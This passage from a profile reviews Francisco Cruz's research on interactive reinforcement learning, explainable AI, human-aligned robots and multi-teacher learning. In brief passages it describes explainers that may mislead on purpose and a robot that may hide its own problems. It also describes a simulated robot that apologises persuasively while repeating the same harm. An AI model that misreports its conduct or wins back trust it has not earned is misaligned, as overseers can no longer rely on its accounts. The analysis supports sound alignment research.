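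Informative advice, which recommends an action, was correct 94.9% of the time, compared with 48.5% for evaluative advice, which rates an action. Advisers who recommended actions did so on 47% of steps, while those who rated actions did so on 27%. Of the ratings, 66% were positive.

Accuracy below 50% on yes-or-no questions suggests a problem with timing rather than judgement, as Bignold and colleagues also propose. Late advice to go "left" is usually still right, because the best direction seldom changes from one step to the next, but a late "no" may be applied to a different action that was correct. The researchers had also told everyone the solution beforehand, which removed the hard part of giving instructions for the informative group. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that people are bad at judging actions than the raw numbers suggest.

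The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in how often people gave advice has a p-value of 0.11, which would not normally count as significant. The researchers counted it as significant by setting their threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another of their results.

Most agents discard advice once they have used it, and repeating it is tedious for a person. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) had the agent store the advice instead. When the agent returned to a state, it followed the stored advice with a probability that started at 80% and fell by 5% with each attempt. The decline was important because an agent that always followed its stored advice eventually got stuck repeating its teacher's mistakes.

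The advisers here were programs, set to give advice as accurately and as often as the people in the trial. An agent that stored informative advice learned faster than one that didn't, and needed 255 pieces of advice on average instead of 134,590. An agent that stored evaluative advice learned faster than one with no adviser, even when the advice was wrong more than half the time. But when informative advice was right only 47% of the time, storing it did more harm than good.

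Bignold and his co-authors then let the adviser give rules that covered many states at once. For Mountain Car, the adviser gave two rules, which were to accelerate right when moving right and to accelerate left otherwise. Agents with these rules did about as well as agents that received 254 separate tips. In a simulated driving task, two rules for steering away from obstacles matched 232 tips.

Bignold and colleagues organised the rules using a technique called ripple-down rules. When the adviser disagrees with the agent's next action, the program shows the earlier situation that led to the existing rule. The adviser points out what is different now, and the program adds the new rule as an exception, so the adviser doesn't need to understand the whole set of rules. But the simulated advisers had ready-made rules, and the researchers did not measure how long a person would take to think of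 them. A beginner may need more effort to think of two good rules than to press a key a few dozen times.

### Levels of explanation and Broad-XAI

People often want to know more about a machine's behaviour than a percentage can convey. Dazeley led two papers on this wider problem. Cruz was the last of six authors on the first and the last of three on the second, so the framework is best described as Dazeley's work, with Cruz as a contributor.

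In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) argued that most research explains only how a system turned one input into one output. Their example was a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The table matches the levels with explanations such a car might offer.

| Level | What it explains | Possible explanation from the car |
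|---|---|---|
| Zero-order (reaction) | How the system interpreted its input | It did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle |
| First-order (disposition) | Its current goal or objective | It was staying in the right lane for an exit |
| Second-order (social) | Its prediction of what others intend | It expected the person to give way |
| Nth-order (cultural) | What it thinks others expect of it | It believed the person expected it to continue |
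| Meta | How it produced the explanation | How it selected these reasons from the possible ones |

Cruz's probability of success fits best at the first-order level, since it refers to the robot's goal. It doesn't cover the robot's beliefs about the people around it.

The Uber case also shows a difficulty with relying on a machine's account of its own reasoning. According to preliminary findings that Dazeley and his co-authors cite, the system detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary. The car did not brake because emergency braking had been left off to avoid erratic driving. A full explanation would need to include this design decision as well as the car's perceptions and goals.

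Dazeley and colleagues use the name Broad-XAI (broad explainable artificial intelligence) for a system that combines all these levels into one explanation suited to the listener. They see this as a conversation in which the system finds the causes of an event, judges what the person already understands, and adjusts its answer as the person asks more. They warn that an explainer may give the wrong causes, or even mislead on purpose, so they want people to be able to verify how the system produced its explanation.

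*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) proposed reinforcement learning as the basis for such a system. An image classifier treats each picture separately, but a reinforcement learning agent reaches each state because of what it did in the one before. Its history therefore contains a chain of causes that it could use to explain why it acted. Its reward also represents a goal, which it can report at the first-order level. Both papers are surveys with a conceptual framework, and neither tests a working Broad-XAI system on users. The levels paper has still been influential, with 108 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications.

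Researchers have since begun to build parts of this. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) separates two features that Cruz's survey had combined: how much detail a robot gives about what it is doing, and whether it gives a reason. It combines high and low settings of each to produce four levels of explanation to compare. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes explanatory dialogue as still at an early stage of practical development, and cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which conversational explanations improved people's productivity and the quality of their sentences. That is stronger evidence of benefit than a usefulness rating, although the task was scientific writing rather than work with a robot.

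## UNSW Sydney since 2022: human-aligned learning and several teachers

Cruz became a lecturer in robotics at UNSW Sydney in July 2022. UNSW announced that he was recruiting doctoral students in social and cognitive robotics, reinforcement learning, interactive machine learning, explainability and multi-agent systems.

Cruz co-supervises Mustafa Oltan Sevinc, a doctoral student working on brain-inspired sensing and control for robots. He also co-supervised a 2025 project by Khaja Ahmed Shaik on helping people with paralysis communicate through their brain signals. Other students have written papers with Cruz, but he doesn't necessarily supervise them. Ayala, for example, is a doctoral student at Pernambuco.

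### The case for human-aligned reinforcement learning

Cruz's most direct statement on alignment is a short editorial he wrote with four co-editors, *Human-aligned reinforcement learning for autonomous agents and robots* (Cruz, Karimpanal et al., 2023). He and his co-editors called it "imperative" to keep agents' behaviour "aligned with human interests and social values", and argued that an agent without such constraints can do particular damage if it has a physical body or gradually gains independence.

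They also expected human advice to make agents learn faster, which matters most for robots because real trials are costly. They wrote that an agent would ideally also explain its actions and perhaps predict what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Cruz had already made the argument about speed in his thesis, but the concern about growing independence is new. The editors did not define human interests or discuss whose interests should take priority when people disagree.

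The editorial introduced 17 papers in a special issue of *Neural Computing and Applications*. Cruz was still at Deakin when he became the issue's lead guest editor. The call for papers set a December 2021 deadline and invited work on explainability, interactivity, safety and ethics, including moral uncertainty.

Most of the accepted papers concern interaction and explanation. Love and colleagues designed an agent that estimates how reliable each of its advisers is and weighs their advice accordingly. Harnack and colleagues found that no single frequency of feedback is best for every task. Pierson and colleagues found that people's trust in an explanation did not directly correspond to their performance, which is a reason to be cautious about studies like Cruz's that ask people to rate explanations.

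Only Krening applied an ethical theory directly, using Q-learning to model utilitarian decisions. Some of the other papers, such as a study of training an agent to balance a pole, have little to do with human values. Cruz co-authored three of the 17: the Broad-XAI survey, a study by Millán-Arias and colleagues of how close a robot should come to a person, and the first paper on AI apology.

In May 2024, the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) included a workshop on the same topics as the special issue. Universidad Andres Bello (2024), where Cruz's co-editor Miguel Solis works, hosted the workshop's website. The organisers complained that most research on reinforcement learning ignored human factors.

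Cruz does not appear to have published a personal position on catastrophic AI risk, AI regulation or the dangers of large language models.

### A robot that apologises

Hadassah Harland, a Deakin researcher, led three papers with Cruz that deal with alignment more concretely. She ran the experiments and wrote the initial draft for the first paper, on which Cruz was the fourth of five authors.

In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) proposed a cycle called "act, assess, apologise". The robot acts, then watches the user for a bad reaction and checks whether its own recent behaviour could have caused it. If so, it admits the harm, explains the cause, says what it will do differently and changes its behaviour.

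The change requires no further training. The robot has already learned a separate set of Q-values for each objective, and the apology only changes how it weighs them. Each objective i has a value Uᵢ and a threshold Tᵢ. The robot takes the objectives in a fixed order and compares its options by

min(Uᵢ, Tᵢ)

An option therefore gets no credit for exceeding a threshold at this stage. If options tie on every objective, the robot compares their full values in the same order. Setting a threshold to the lowest possible value switches that objective off, because every option meets it.

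The researchers tested this in a simulated living room, where the robot had to collect rubbish and return home. It earned 50 points for finishing and lost 1 for each step. On two separate objectives, it lost 50 points for leaving a table out of place and 50 for running over the cat's tail. The researchers designed two layouts in which no route could avoid both penalties.

In the first layout, the shortest route takes 5 steps and moves the table. A 15-step route leaves the table alone but disturbs the cat.

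| Route | Task | Table | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 45 | −50 | 0 |
| 15 steps | 35 | 0 | −50 |

Both routes meet the thresholds of 35, −50 and −50 on every objective, so the robot takes the short one, which has the higher task value. If the user objects to the moved table, the robot apologises and raises the table's threshold to 0. The short route doesn't meet the new threshold, so the robot should switch to the long one.

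The robot never learned the 15-step route. It usually left the table in place by not finishing the task, in some cases repeating a useless action for 1,000 steps. The researchers tried eight initial combinations of thresholds. In four of them, the share of attempts that left the table in place rose by 70 to 90 percentage points after the apologies, but the share that completed the task fell by 70 points.

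Harland and colleagues consider it desirable for a robot to abandon its task when it can't otherwise avoid serious harm. In this case, though, the robot could have dealt with both the table and the rubbish for a user who cared only about the table. It gave up because it had not learned the better route.

The second layout gave better results for a user who cared only about the cat. In seven of the eight initial combinations, the share of attempts that spared the cat rose by 80 to 100 percentage points, while task completion fell by only 10 points.

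In either layout, a user who cared about both the table and the cat saw an improvement in only one of them. In all 800 attempts in the second layout, the robot disturbed the cat, apologised and then disturbed it again. The researchers scored these apologies as 99% accurate because the score measured whether the robot correctly identified the cause of a complaint, not whether it fixed the problem. They programmed the robot to admit that it could not improve further instead of repeating its promise.

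The simulated user also made the assessment stage much easier than it would be in a home. The robot could read this user's mood perfectly, and nothing except the robot upset the user, whereas a real person might frown because of a phone call.

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, extended the idea to users whose preferences differ or change. The robot would start with a default policy, observe the user's face and voice, and move gradually towards a policy that suited them better. One formula they suggest for changing the priority of objective i is

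Δᵢ = αᵢ ζ (observed reward − ideal reward) − τᵢ

Here ζ is the user's reaction, which is negative when they are displeased, αᵢ sets the size of the adjustment, and τᵢ is a threshold for making one. If the reward is below the ideal and the user is displeased, both terms are negative, so their product is positive and the priority rises. A neutral reaction makes the product zero and leaves −τᵢ, so with a positive threshold the robot would gradually lower the priority of things a contented user still cared about. A working system would need to use the threshold as a cut-off instead.

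This paper is a proposal without experiments. It warns that a robot that reviews its own behaviour may hide problems, and that the robot can correct a mistake only after making it. It therefore recommends combining the method with attempts to predict preferences.

The third paper, *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025), reviews research on AI apology from 2020 to 2023. It identifies twelve components of an apology, including taking responsibility, expressing regret, offering repair and keeping the promise to reform. The living-room robot could explain and promise, but its apology did not include repairing the harm.

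They also found few technical implementations, since most researchers had studied how people react to apologies. An apology can restore trust, but they warn that too much trust can lead people to rely on a machine when they shouldn't. For example, if the robot that kept disturbing the cat apologised persuasively, its user might trust it again even though its behaviour had not changed.

### Which teacher a robot listens to

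In Hamburg, Cruz had studied which trained agent would make the best teacher. At UNSW, he and Maher Mesto did two studies of learners with several teachers, both using small simulated grids.

In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) trained five artificial teachers to reach the same corner of a 10 by 10 grid, each using different rewards. A new learner then chose which teacher to consult.

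| Teacher | Reward for reaching the goal | Penalty per step | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, high reward | 100 | 0.1 | 0.7% |
| T1, low penalty | 10 | 0.01 | 4.7% |
| T2, balanced | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4% |
| T3, high penalty | 10 | 1.0 | 0.0% |
| T4, "conservative" | 5 | 0.05 | 93.2% |

The more exact figure for T4 is 93.16%. Mesto and Cruz give T0's share as 0.7% in a chart but 1.49% in their summary. Either way, the learner overwhelmingly chose the teacher with the smallest goal reward.

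The learner picked the teacher with the highest total reward so far:

chosen teacher = the i with the largest rᵢ(0) + rᵢ(1) + … + rᵢ(t − 1)

where rᵢ is the reward credited to teacher i at each step. Mesto and Cruz attribute the result to the step penalties. A beginner often fails, so teachers with small penalties lose less and keep higher totals. The learner then consults them more, which gives them more chances to add to their lead.

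The figures for T1 don't fit this explanation. T1 had a smaller penalty than T4 (0.01 against 0.05) and a larger goal reward (10 against 5), yet the learner chose it only 4.7% of the time. With each teacher's rewards, a direct walk of 18 steps between opposite corners earns 9.83 from T1 and 4.15 from T4. If the learner takes a hundred steps without reaching the goal, it loses 1 point with T1 and 5 with T4, before any penalty for running out of time. Unless the penalty for running out of time differed between teachers, T1 should have given the higher total whether or not the learner reached the goal.

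T4 may simply have given better advice. To make the teachers differ, Mesto and Cruz also gave each one its own starting square and exploration rate, and T4's rate was the highest at 0.3. A teacher that explores more learns about more of the grid, which would fit Cruz's earlier finding that broad experience makes a better teacher. They could test this by swapping the starting squares and exploration rates between teachers while keeping the rewards the same.

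The name "conservative" is also misleading. Mesto and Cruz suggest that the preference could act as a safeguard in robots, but the grid had no dangerous squares or risky shortcuts, and all five reward schemes favoured a short route to the same corner. The selection rule measures only total reward, not risk or consistency. The result therefore does not show that learners prefer safer teachers. Mesto and Cruz do say that the pattern needs testing in more complex settings.

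The thresholds of 0.6 came from a separate experiment in the same paper, in which the goal moved every ten attempts among the four corners and the centre. Five teachers, all with the same rewards, each specialised in one location, and the program sent the learner to the specialist for the current goal. Mesto and Cruz varied how often the teacher was available and how often its advice was right. Cruz had earlier called the second of these the consistency of feedback. Wrong advice was always the worst action the teacher knew.

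The next table gives the average reward per attempt. Learners without a teacher averaged −15.83.

| Accuracy | Available 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −6.2 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| 80% | −9.1 | −1.4 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| 60% | −10.5 | −4.3 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| 40% | −11.3 | −8.9 | −4.9 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 20% | −13.5 | −12.2 | −11.0 | −9.0 | −6.2 |

Mesto and Cruz conclude that the teacher's availability and accuracy must both reach 60%, and that the method fails catastrophically below that. But the results in the table change gradually, and more of one makes up for less of the other. A perfectly accurate teacher was useful at 40% availability, and one that was always available still produced a positive reward at 40% accuracy.

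Some of the reported results also conflict. Mesto and Cruz give an average reward of 9.23 and a success rate of 85% with perfect advice. The reward is at most 10 for a success and at most −10 for a failure. An 85% success rate therefore limits the average to 7, so the two figures can't describe the same set of attempts.

The value of 0.6 might not apply to other tasks. In the grid, a learner can usually undo a wrong step with the next one, but in Cruz's table-cleaning task, even 80% accuracy was too low to help.

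In the second study, *The Consensus Paradox*, Mesto and Cruz (2026) tested what happens when a learner combines advice from four expert teachers in a grid where the goal moves. In one method, the teachers voted on each action, and the more confident teachers had more influence. This method produced the most agreement among the teachers but a success rate of only 32.3%, compared with 34.5% when the learner picked a teacher at random.

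They explain that a teacher can remain confident after its knowledge is out of date. If the goal moves, three teachers who still point confidently to its old location will outvote the one who is right. Agreement among teachers is therefore a poor sign of good advice when the task changes.

The evidence for a wider rule is weaker. The two methods differed by only 2.2 percentage points, and both failed about two-thirds of the time. Across 30 random seeds, disagreement and success had a correlation of 0.277, so disagreement accounted for about 8% of the variation in success. A robot would need to know which teacher is up to date, and it can't work that out from disagreement alone.

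### Language models and robot safety

Several of Cruz's recent papers apply language models to robots. At the 2025 conference on human-robot interaction, he and his co-authors presented a robotic arm that draws with guidance from a language model, and a method for adjusting a model's performance and a robot's output in real time. UNSW also lists a 2024 paper by Althobaiti, Ayala and five others, with Cruz as last author, titled *How Can LLMs and Knowledge Graphs Contribute to Robot Safety?* A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, for example that a stove is hot. The paper combines these graphs with few-shot learning, in which a model works from a handful of examples.

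The research on conversation continues with PERCY ("Personal Emotional Robotic Conversational System"), a companion robot. Universidad Central de Chile lists the paper, by Meng, Althubyani and colleagues, in the 2026 proceedings of the Australasian Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Many of the same researchers released MERCI, a dataset of personal and emotional conversations, in 2024.

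Cruz's other 2026 papers include a survey of how computers estimate the position of a human body from images, and a method that uses sound and depth to pick out objects in video. He has also returned to contextual affordances, the predictions he used in Hamburg to speed up learning. Three papers from 2024 apply them to safety in robot exploration, grasping and choosing actions.

### Where he has published

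The table counts publications in the main venues, based on UNSW's lists from early 2026. It leaves out one duplicate entry, and eight conference papers on urology and pelvic pain by another F. Cruz. The lists did not yet include the survey on body position, which would add one to the total for *Artificial Intelligence Review*, or the paper on conservative bias, which would add one to the total for the Australasian robotics conference.

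Most of these venues specialise in robotics, neural networks or computational intelligence, and none specialises in AI safety. *Neural Computing and Applications* has the most items of any journal, partly because four of its seven, including the editorial, are from the special issue.

| Venue | Type | Items |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE Latin American Conference on Computational Intelligence | Conference | 8 |
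| *Neural Computing and Applications* | Journal | 7 |
| International Conference on Development and Learning | Conference | 5 |
| International Joint Conference on Neural Networks | Conference | 4 |
| Australasian Conference on Robotics and Automation | Conference | 4 |
| International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction | Conference | 3 |
| International Conference of the Chilean Computer Science Society | Conference | 3 |
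| International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems | Conference | 2 |
| European Symposium on Artificial Neural Networks | Conference | 2 |
| *Artificial Intelligence Review* | Journal | 2 |
| *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems* | Journal | 2 |
| *IEEE Access* | Journal | 2 |
| *Sensors* | Journal | 2 |
| *Algorithms* | Journal | 2 |
| *Applied Sciences* | Journal | 2 |
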